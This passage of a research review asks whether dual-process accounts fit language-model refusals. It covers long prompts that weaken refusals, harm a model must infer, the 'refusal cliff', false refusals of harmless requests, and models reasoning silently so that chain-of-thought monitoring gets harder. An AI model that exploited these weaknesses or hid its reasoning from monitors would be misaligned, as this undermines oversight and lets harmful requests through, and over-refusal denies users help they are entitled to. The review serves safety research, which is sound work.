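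Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of load inside the models. They took 30 measurements of a model's activations as it processed a prompt, such as how strong the activations were and how much they changed from layer to layer. They used these measurements to train a small network to distinguish the low-load version of a problem from the high-load version. Its output, the Extraneous Load Score, runs from 0 to 1.

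On new problems, the score almost always ranked the high-load version above the low-load one when the difference was a second task or shuffled statements (an AUC of at least 0.998, where guessing gives 0.5). Other researchers had used entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each token as it writes, as a sign of load. Its AUC was only 0.62 for second tasks and 0.61 for shuffling. A model can be confident and wrong, and its uncertainty may reflect a hard problem as easily as a badly presented one. The new score mostly separates the two, since harder maths problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points but moved the score by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load.

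It's less clear that the score measures strain. It identified second tasks almost perfectly even when they hardly affected accuracy, so it may only detect that a second task is present. When Gupta and colleagues left second tasks out of its training, it detected them little better than chance. Cognitive load in people is supposed to be demand on a single limited store, but these results give no sign of one common quantity in models.

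CogLoadBench measures whether a model answers correctly, not whether it refuses. A model that fails to follow a shuffled maths problem might still recognise a plainly harmful request.

### Instructions that models forget

Following an instruction about the form of an answer is a little closer to refusing, because both restrict what a model writes while it works on something else. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compared following such instructions to prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People do this less reliably when busy.

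Mittal gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B writing tasks with a formatting instruction, such as using only capital letters, and then added other tasks to the prompt. Mittal summarises the fall in compliance with the formatting instruction as 2% to 21%. Compliance fell by 1 to 6 percentage points when the added task was one trivia question, and by 17 to 20 points when it was five maths problems.

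The effect depended heavily on the type of instruction. Adding a single maths problem cut DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to end on a particular phrase by 50 percentage points. Compliance with instructions to avoid something, such as commas or certain words, barely fell. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply "never use a comma" at every token, whereas an instruction about the ending matters only once, hundreds of tokens later. Each type had only six instructions, each tested in three runs, so one answer changes a model's compliance rate for that type by almost six points.

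Some of the apparent forgetting could be a misunderstanding. If a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds a maths problem, a model might put the phrase at the end of the essay and the solution after it, which the automatic check would count as a failure. Instructions to avoid something don't have this ambiguity.

Mittal found that compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt highlighted the instruction and repeated a reminder at the end. But the prompts with reminders also left out the original writing task, which may partly explain why the models often did better with them than in the baseline with no added work.

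At most, the result makes it plausible that a model will still refuse when it has a second task. Like the robust instructions, refusal involves avoiding something. But a model can usually leave out commas and still do everything the user wants, which it can't do when it refuses a harmful request. Refusal also comes from training, so the prompt contains no instruction for the model to lose track of.

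Developers sometimes also write safety rules into a prompt, often alongside many others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once. With 80 rules, no model ever followed all of them. Perfect compliance would fall sharply as rules were added even if a model followed each one as reliably as before. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of 10 rules about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and all of 80 rules less than 2% of the time (0.95⁸⁰).

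### Working memory and attention

Human working memory holds only a few items, so an unrelated task can push something out. A language model keeps its whole prompt available, up to a limit that is often hundreds of thousands of tokens. But it has to divide its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to a relevant fact as:

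a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

Here s* is a score for how well the fact matches the model's query, and the s_j are the scores of everything else. If the fact scores 5 and a thousand irrelevant tokens each score −4, the fact still gets about 89% of the attention. If there are instead three rival statements that also score 5, it gets 25%.

Liu tested this on five small models by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asking for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one of the models was right at least 96% of the time. When statements in the same format as the hidden one replaced the filler, it was right 11% to 21% of the time. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. Across the five models, the share of attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in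 the drop in performance, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so the link between attention and performance is a correlation.

This is quite different from a full working memory. The dots in human experiments are supposed to interfere even though they have nothing to do with the dilemma, but unrelated text barely affected most of these models. Similarly, extra problems in CogLoadBench hurt performance most in the analogy task, where each one suggested another possible rule. If refusals depend on attention in the same way, unrelated material should not weaken them, but material that competes with the signs of harm for attention should. Finding a code is much simpler than judging harm, however, so the result may not apply to refusals.

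In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that longer prompts do hurt reasoning. They stretched 1,000 multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens each by inserting irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of the questions word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they used blank space instead, or hid the added text from the model's attention but left a gap of the same length.

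Liu replies that hidden filler isn't a fair test of length, because models rarely see such gaps in training. In the code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Blank space also seems to lower accuracy for reasons other than length. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Liu didn't test longer visible text on these questions, so Du and colleagues could still be right about very long prompts.

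### Refusals in long prompts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) directly tested refusals in crowded prompts. They gave harmful tasks to four models working as agents, meaning they could use tools such as a search engine, and followed each task with up to 200,000 tokens of random text.

The effect of added text differed by model. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks with no added text and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the text grew. The paper's abstract gives its final rate as about 10%, but the main text reports that the rate fell by half. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths and then more as it approached its limit. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.

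These changes don't show that the models became more or less careful. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok refused less often but also failed at the tasks it attempted. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

Eliav's results make that more likely. In a second experiment, he asked models harmless questions about an invented world described in a long document. As the document approached a model's length limit, refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% of questions. An increase in refusals of harmful requests in a very long prompt could have the same cause.

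Random text is also poor filler for measuring load, because models rarely encounter long stretches of it. Hadeliya and colleagues also tried fiction, relevant encyclopedia articles and descriptions of other tasks, and found that GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks least well when the filler described other tasks. That fits the idea of competition, but it concerns the model's ability to complete harmful tasks rather than its willingness to attempt them.

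### Pictures as distraction

A picture unrelated to a request may be the closest thing to a pure distraction. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent openly harmful requests to ten models that accept images. On average, the models refused 92.6% of the requests with no image, 92.5% with a blank image and 95.0% with an unrelated, harmless photograph. If processing an image uses up some resource needed for refusing, the photograph should have lowered the refusal rate.

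A harmful picture lowered the average refusal rate slightly, to 90.9%. Most models changed little, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half of the cases where this model switched from refusing to helping, it mentioned the picture first, so it may have been responding to the picture's content. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused more often with any kind of image than with none.

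The result is different for moral dilemmas. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented dilemmas to six models as a short text, as a picture containing that text, and as the model's own written description of the picture. The description includes the picture's extra detail, so comparing the two separates the effect of added information from the effect of visual input.

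The researchers varied how many people an action would save and how many it would kill, from ten deaths for each life saved to ten lives saved for each death. With the short text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With the picture, it chose to act 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely chose to act when it read the text and almost always did when it saw the picture, even when acting would kill ten people to save one. The written descriptions mostly gave the same results as the short text.

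Yang and colleagues interpret this through dual-process theory, suggesting that pictures trigger fast, intuitive judgment. But Greene's model predicts that people who rely on intuition will make fewer sacrifices, not that they will ignore the numbers or sacrifice ten people for one. In the CNI model's terms, LLaMA lost sensitivity to consequences, and LLaVA seems to have lost its preference for inaction too. The pictures also presented the dilemma itself, so they weren't a second task. The researchers also propose a simpler explanation, which is that developers do most safety training on text, so it affects judgments about pictures less.

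Gemini-2.5-flash often refused to answer the dilemmas as text or as descriptions, but almost never refused when it saw the picture. Yet the number of lives at stake affected its choices in much the same way in all three formats. This also suggests that the pictures did not weaken its deliberation in general, since that should have impaired its weighing of lives as well as its refusals.

### Harm that the model has to infer

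Refusing should most resemble a deliberate check when no sentence in a prompt states the harmful aim and a model can recognise it only by combining information from different places. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on stated and inferred versions of the same harmful aims. The table shows the average share of safe responses, which are those that did not fully meet the harmful request.

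| Added text | Harm stated | Harm inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| To 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| To 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Having to infer the harm made much more difference than length did. It lowered the rate of safe responses by 45 points even with no added text. Lengthening the prompt to 64,000 tokens lowered the rate by a further 13 points when the harm had to be inferred, and by 5 points when it was stated. Results also varied by model. At the greatest length, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 75% to 82% of the inferred-harm requests, depending on how much inference they required, while Gemini-3-flash responded safely to 2% to 14%.

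To check whether the models failed because they hadn't worked out what the prompt was about, Fu and colleagues gave some of them harmless aims to infer in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b correctly inferred at least 95% of the harmless aims, but gave safe responses to only 40% to 53% of the harmful ones. Evidently, it could combine the information but often didn't treat the result as a reason to refuse.

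The contrast fits the idea that a model uses something like a fast rule to refuse when harm is stated, but needs a deliberate check when it has to infer the harm. Safety training could also produce this contrast without any difference in deliberation. If most training examples state the harm openly, the model has had little practice at refusing when it has to infer the harm.

The same problem arises with pictures. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests whose harm emerges only when several images are taken together. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 15% for GPT-5.1 to 88% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. These rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the study kept only requests that had already drawn a harmful answer from another model.

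Some models gave safe answers because they misunderstood the request. Misunderstanding accounted for nearly half of the safe answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older model designed for single images. By contrast, 87% of GPT-5.1's safe answers were refusals that correctly identified the harm. A crowded prompt could therefore make a weak model look safer by making harmful requests harder for it to understand.

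Chen and colleagues also measured how widely the models spread their attention. On average, attention was more concentrated for unsafe answers than for safe ones. They suggest that models can focus on solving the puzzle and neglect safety. The finding is only a correlation, but it doesn't look like the unsafe answers came from spreading attention too widely.

### Separating load from other causes

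If a model refuses less in a crowded prompt, load is only one possible reason. Each of the others needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Add the same amount of ordinary, unrelated text in the same position, and leave it visible |
| Failure to infer the harm | State the harm openly in the same prompt, and test whether the model can infer a harmless aim of the same kind |
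| Unfamiliar conditions | Train the model on harmless prompts with the same length and layout, then test it again |
| Load | Compare an easy second task with a hard one of the same length and format |

Researchers could control for unfamiliarity by training a copy of the model on crowded prompts, but Cao and colleagues found that further training on harmless data can make a model refuse less. Researchers would therefore need a second copy with the same amount of training on short, simple prompts. The difference between the two copies would show how much familiarity with crowded prompts matters.

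For load, researchers should also check that the model does the second task, since a model that skips it is under no load. Psychologists check this by asking people to reproduce the dot pattern they memorized. Showing that the hard version of the task also lowers accuracy on ordinary reasoning problems would help confirm that it is demanding for a model and not just for a person.

An experiment can then distinguish the two versions of the load prediction if it includes harmless requests. Both imply that the model's sensitivity, its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, will fall, but they imply opposite changes in its threshold for refusing. If the fast-rule version is right, the model will refuse about as many harmful requests as before but more harmless ones, so its threshold will fall. If the deliberate-check version is right, it will refuse fewer harmful requests and about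 as many harmless ones, so its threshold will rise.

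## Does reasoning before answering improve a model's safety judgments?

Developers can set how much text many models write before answering, so researchers can vary deliberation more directly than psychologists can with deadlines or patterns of dots. If the deliberation prediction holds for safety, a model that reasons first should refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Many researchers describe a direct answer in such tests as intuition and written reasoning as deliberation.

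### Is written reasoning a kind of deliberation?

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, make this assumption openly and give some evidence for it. They studied agents that shop on a website, with reasoning switched off or set to high effort. Before the main experiment, they asked the six underlying models to count how often a letter occurs in a word, which people can't reliably do by intuition. The models were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning off and 99.3% with high effort. Most of the gain came from invented words, whose letter counts the models couldn't have memorised.

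GPT-3 often gave the tempting answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, and models that reason step by step make fewer mistakes of this kind. Written reasoning also works somewhat like working memory. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much in one step of computation, so for a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. Evans and Stanovich define deliberate processing by its need for working memory, so this is a closer parallel to deliberate processing than the extra time that reasoning takes.

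However, the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, one token at a time. The comparison with people could still hold, because people may have only one process too, as some critics of Greene argue. But this design gives us no reason to expect that extra text will check the model's first answer, as dual-process theorists usually say deliberation does. The extra text could just as well elaborate on that answer.

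Training also shapes the reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning tends to precede highly rated answers, and developers can train the model on examples of how to reason about harmful requests. A model could therefore learn to write "this could cause harm" as automatically as it writes "I'm sorry", so lengthy reasoning wouldn't necessarily show that it had deliberated.

Models can also reason without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves with some changes in architecture and as the pretrained model's perplexity falls. Lower perplexity here means that the model predicts text better in general, not that a particular request is more expected. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can give a model more control over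 what its written reasoning contains. According to a news report that Hashim describes, OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

Switching off written reasoning therefore doesn't leave pure intuition, especially in a very capable model. If a model gives the same verdict with and without written reasoning, it may have ignored what it wrote, or it may have reasoned silently to the same conclusion when writing was off. Halimeh and colleagues accept much of this. They apply the analogy only to how models behave and don't claim that a model contains two systems.

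### Training models to reason about safety

In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method for teaching its early reasoning models safety rules directly rather than leaving them to infer the rules from example answers. OpenAI first had a model write reasoning that referred to the relevant rules, which were in its prompt. It then trained on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learned to recall them. In a second stage, another model that could see the rules graded the answers. OpenAI reported that its models became better at resisting attempts to get around their safety training and refused fewer harmless requests.

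The deliberation prediction implies an improvement on both counts. But the method taught models the rules as well as a habit of reasoning about them, and a model that knows the rules in more detail might judge requests better even without writing out its reasoning first.

Other groups have since trained models to reason about what a user intends. Kim and Kumar (2026) say in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that these methods have only partly reduced false refusals, because the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have reached anyway. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, and used an automatic moderation tool to score how harmful the reasoning and the answers were. For most prompts, the reasoning stayed safe. When it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Models working on maths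 problems can notice a mistake and correct it, but these models seldom did so when reasoning about safety.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the models fail to consider alternatives. All the prompts were harmful, and a model that recognises a request for help with blackmail doesn't need to plan the blackmail before refusing. The tool also scores the content of the text, so a model that wrote "this could be a novelist's question or a real threat" would probably count as having reasoned safely, even though it had weighed two interpretations. Ambiguous requests would have been a better test, and Kim and Kumar acknowledge that theirs weren't ambiguous.

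Their remedy was to train a small model with two competing rewards. On harmful requests, the total was:

reward = (harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a limit of 0.3) + (safety of the answer)

One training method is based on the idea that a model will judge requests better if it first explores the worst interpretation and then returns to a safe answer. When the researchers applied the total reward to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests, where the answers became less helpful. The training worked only when they rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. The researchers report that the finished 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and false refusals better than other open models of its size and type.

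A model that learns to stop after starting to comply hasn't necessarily learned to deliberate. In an abridged example from the paper, the model plans how to obtain someone's private images for blackmail and then writes that it should stop, apparently without having learned anything new about the request. Training had rewarded this sequence, so the change may be as automatic as an immediate refusal.

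### Reasons in the training examples

Kim and Kim compared the effect of reasoning at the time of answering with the effect of reasons in the training data. They divided each refusal in their training examples into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons for it. They then trained copies of each model on the statement alone, the reasons alone, or both. They tested each copy on two sets of harmless requests that contain alarming words, once with the usual prompt and once with a prompt that cued the model to reason first. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B properly answered these requests.

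| Training refusals contained | First set, usual prompt | First set, reason first | Second set, usual prompt | Second set, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reasons | 39% | 41% | 41% | 44% |
| Statement only | 48% | 47% | 44% | 47% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 72% | 60% | 65% |

Among the copies trained on both the statement and the reasons, the cue to reason first changed the share of requests answered by at most three percentage points in any of the four models. Leaving the statement out of the training examples raised Llama's share by 32 points on one set and 19 on the other. A single sentence of reasons worked about as well as the full version, so the length of the examples doesn't explain the increase.

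The position of the refusal mattered too. When Kim and Kim kept both parts but moved the refusal to the end, Llama answered 60% of the first set and 54% of the second. Another experiment suggests that this came from removing the fixed opening rather than from giving reasons before deciding. When the researchers added "Thank you for asking!", which contains no decision, to the start of every reasons-only example, the shares fell from 71% to 44% and from 60% to 46%. Any fixed opening seems to help a model link alarming words in a request to a stock response.

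A model may make fewer false refusals because it better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones (greater sensitivity) or because its threshold for refusing is higher. With reasons only, Llama complied with 2% and 6% of the requests in two harmful sets, compared with 2% in each with the full refusals. Its sensitivity still seems to have improved, with d′ rising from about 1.8 to 2.1 when the two harmful sets are averaged and the harmless ones pooled. By the same calculation, sensitivity also improved for Gemma and Qwen but not for Mistral, whose threshold may simply have risen. These estimates are rough because the models complied with so few harmful requests that a handful of different answers could noticeably change the results.

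The cue had a weak effect on Kim and Kim's lightly trained models, which had never learned to use written reasoning to decide whether to refuse. It could have a stronger effect on reasoning models that have learned to do this.

### When the refusal signal drops

More reasoning can also make a model refuse less. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) followed an internal signal of refusal through the reasoning of several open models. They trained a probe on the activations that accompany refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones. For the activations h at any token, the probe gives a refusal score between 0 and 1:

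score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probe was right on more than 95% of new examples from the same sources.

In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and then levelled off at about the same height as in models that refuse reliably. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens of the reasoning, just before the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which were safer, showed little or no drop, and in such models the score could rise at the end.

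Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 10%. Further safety training on the examples with the largest drop produced similar improvements with less than 2% of the usual training data.

When the same researchers cut the reasoning short and made the models answer at once, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. This is the opposite of what the deliberation prediction implies for harmful requests. But the extra refusals may not reflect better judgment. A model that stops early could be more likely to refuse any request, and testing only harmful requests can't rule this out.

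The score also may not reliably show what a model would have done halfway through its reasoning. All the refusals in the probe's training data followed harmful requests, so a high score may partly reflect a harmful topic. If so, the models had detected the harm but were not yet set to refuse, which would resemble the gap between recognition and refusal that Cao and colleagues found after fine-tuning. The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the models did.

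### Reasons and choices in dilemmas

Moral dilemmas give a closer comparison with the human experiments. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, in which the model had to choose whom to save. Some prompts asked the model to reason step by step before deciding, and others asked it to decide first and then give its reasons. A separate model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight of them consequentialist (appealing to outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (such as protecting the vulnerable).

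The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, which gives a score from −1 to +1. For choices between groups of different sizes, they used a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means always saving the larger group.

| Order | Balance of reasons | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Decision, then reasons | 0.23 | 0.64 |

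Models that reasoned first gave a larger share of deontological reasons but saved the larger group more often. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two measures cover different dilemmas. The share of deontological reasons includes dilemmas with equal numbers on each side, where counting lives can't favor either choice.

Samway and colleagues suggest that when models decide first, they rely on learned associations with kinds of people and then look for a justification. A model might save one doctor instead of five criminals and explain that the doctor will contribute more to society. That counts as a consequentialist reason even though the model let more people die. Models that often appealed to the equal value of every life, a deontological reason in this scheme, tended to save the larger group. The type of reason doesn't determine the choice, a problem Quinlan and Cohen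 also found in studies of people.

The researchers also compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts told to think step by step. The reasoning models saved the larger group more often in all six pairs and gave more consequentialist reasons in five. Most pairs differed in their training, but two pairs each compared a single Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. In those two pairs, the scores for saving the larger group rose only from 0.95 to 1.00 and from 0.92 to 0.94 with reasoning on, though they had little room to rise. Both members of each pair reasoned in writing, so these results compare two kinds of reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

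These shifts go in the direction that Greene's model predicts for people. They aren't strong evidence for it, because choosing which group a car will hit conflicts much less with a rule against harming than pushing a man off a footbridge does. The hybrid model could also explain them, since it allows deliberation to move a verdict either way. Whether the language models' choices improved depends on whether it is right to save the larger group even when, for example, its members are older.

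### Emotional wording

If deliberation restrains emotional reactions, reasoning should make a model less sensitive to emotional wording. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, measured that sensitivity in seven models. They took 4,678 everyday situations on which people disagree and added an emotion to each. For example, "I am buying a purebred puppy" might begin with "Feeling joy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in another. The models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale of 1 to 7.

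Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15 points, and much smaller in GPT-5.1, at +0.12 and −0.24. The researchers also tested reasonable and unreasonable claims about what a person deserves. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary (reasonable) or because she cheated on him (unreasonable). In up to 20% of the groups of claims, adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable versions above the reasonable ones.

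Larger models generally changed their ratings less, but Saim and Jiang didn't compare the same model with more and less reasoning. Reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to prevent such changes. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, reversed the order in 14% to 16% of groups, compared with 7% for Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model. The two also differ in size and training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how reasoning would affect either model.

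It also isn't clear that a model should ignore these emotions. They belong to the person in the story, whereas psychologists who study emotion and judgment usually try to change how the person judging feels. Remorse raised the ratings although it is a negative emotion, and a reader can learn something from it about the person who acted. Relief lowered them, perhaps because it suggests that the person expected trouble. When four people rated 100 of the situations, their ratings didn't consistently drop for negative emotions, but four people are too few to show how people in general respond.

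### Reasoning and nudges

Halimeh and colleagues varied reasoning while keeping the model the same, though they tested shopping choices rather than moral dilemmas. They studied nudges, which steer choices by slightly changing how a website presents the options, without removing any. Each of 3,600 agents bought six groceries, choosing between two products each time. The shop preselected one of the two products for some agents, and for others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers classed the first nudge as automatic, because accepting it takes no thought, and the second as reflective, because it works only if the agent considers the information.

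Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time. With reasoning off, they kept 92% of the preselected products, and high reasoning effort reduced this to 86%. When the target product had the best satisfaction rating, high effort raised the rate at which they chose it from 96% to 98%. The researchers had predicted both changes and conclude that reasoning changes which influences agents respond to rather than making them more robust.

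The effect of reasoning varied more widely between models than the averages suggest. High reasoning effort cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%, about the rate at which it would choose them without a nudge. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction rating 91% of the time with reasoning off and 99% with high effort, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase.

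The second result is not obviously a failure of judgment. The agents were told to learn about the products and pick the ones they preferred, and customer satisfaction is a fair reason to prefer one carton of milk to another. An agent that reads the page more carefully should notice the rating and use it. The preselected option, by contrast, came with no information about quality. Reasoning may therefore have had the same effect in both cases, making the agents rely more on whatever looked like a reason.

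That could be a weakness when a harmful request comes with a plausible excuse, because a model that reasons at length may give the excuse more weight than one that responds only to the alarming words. The same tendency should reduce false refusals when the user's explanation is true. The shopping experiment didn't test refusals, so this remains a prediction.

### When added reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most clearly when a model can't reach the right answer in one step but can work it out from the information it has. This is true of counting letters and of some safety judgments. A model may need to combine several documents to see that a request is harmful, or to notice that a request to "kill" something is about a computer program. If the harm is already plain, extra reasoning adds little, and in some models a correct first reaction weakens as the reasoning continues.

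Even when there is something to work out, whether reasoning affects the answer depends on training. A cue to think first barely helped models with little training, but changing the reasons and openings in their training examples helped a good deal. Kim and Kumar had to reward a model for backtracking before it did so reliably. Yin and colleagues found that some models kept their refusal signal to the end and others lost it, although all reasoned at length.

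A direct test would vary how long one reasoning model reasons about harmful and harmless requests, some with a plain purpose and some with a hidden one. If reasoning improves judgment, the model's sensitivity to the difference between harmful and harmless requests should rise, mostly when the purpose is hidden. If reasoning only makes the model more cautious or more accommodating, its threshold for refusing should move instead. Researchers could also replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length, or with reasoning that reaches the opposite conclusion. If the answer stays the same after both changes, the model wasn't relying on its written reasoning.
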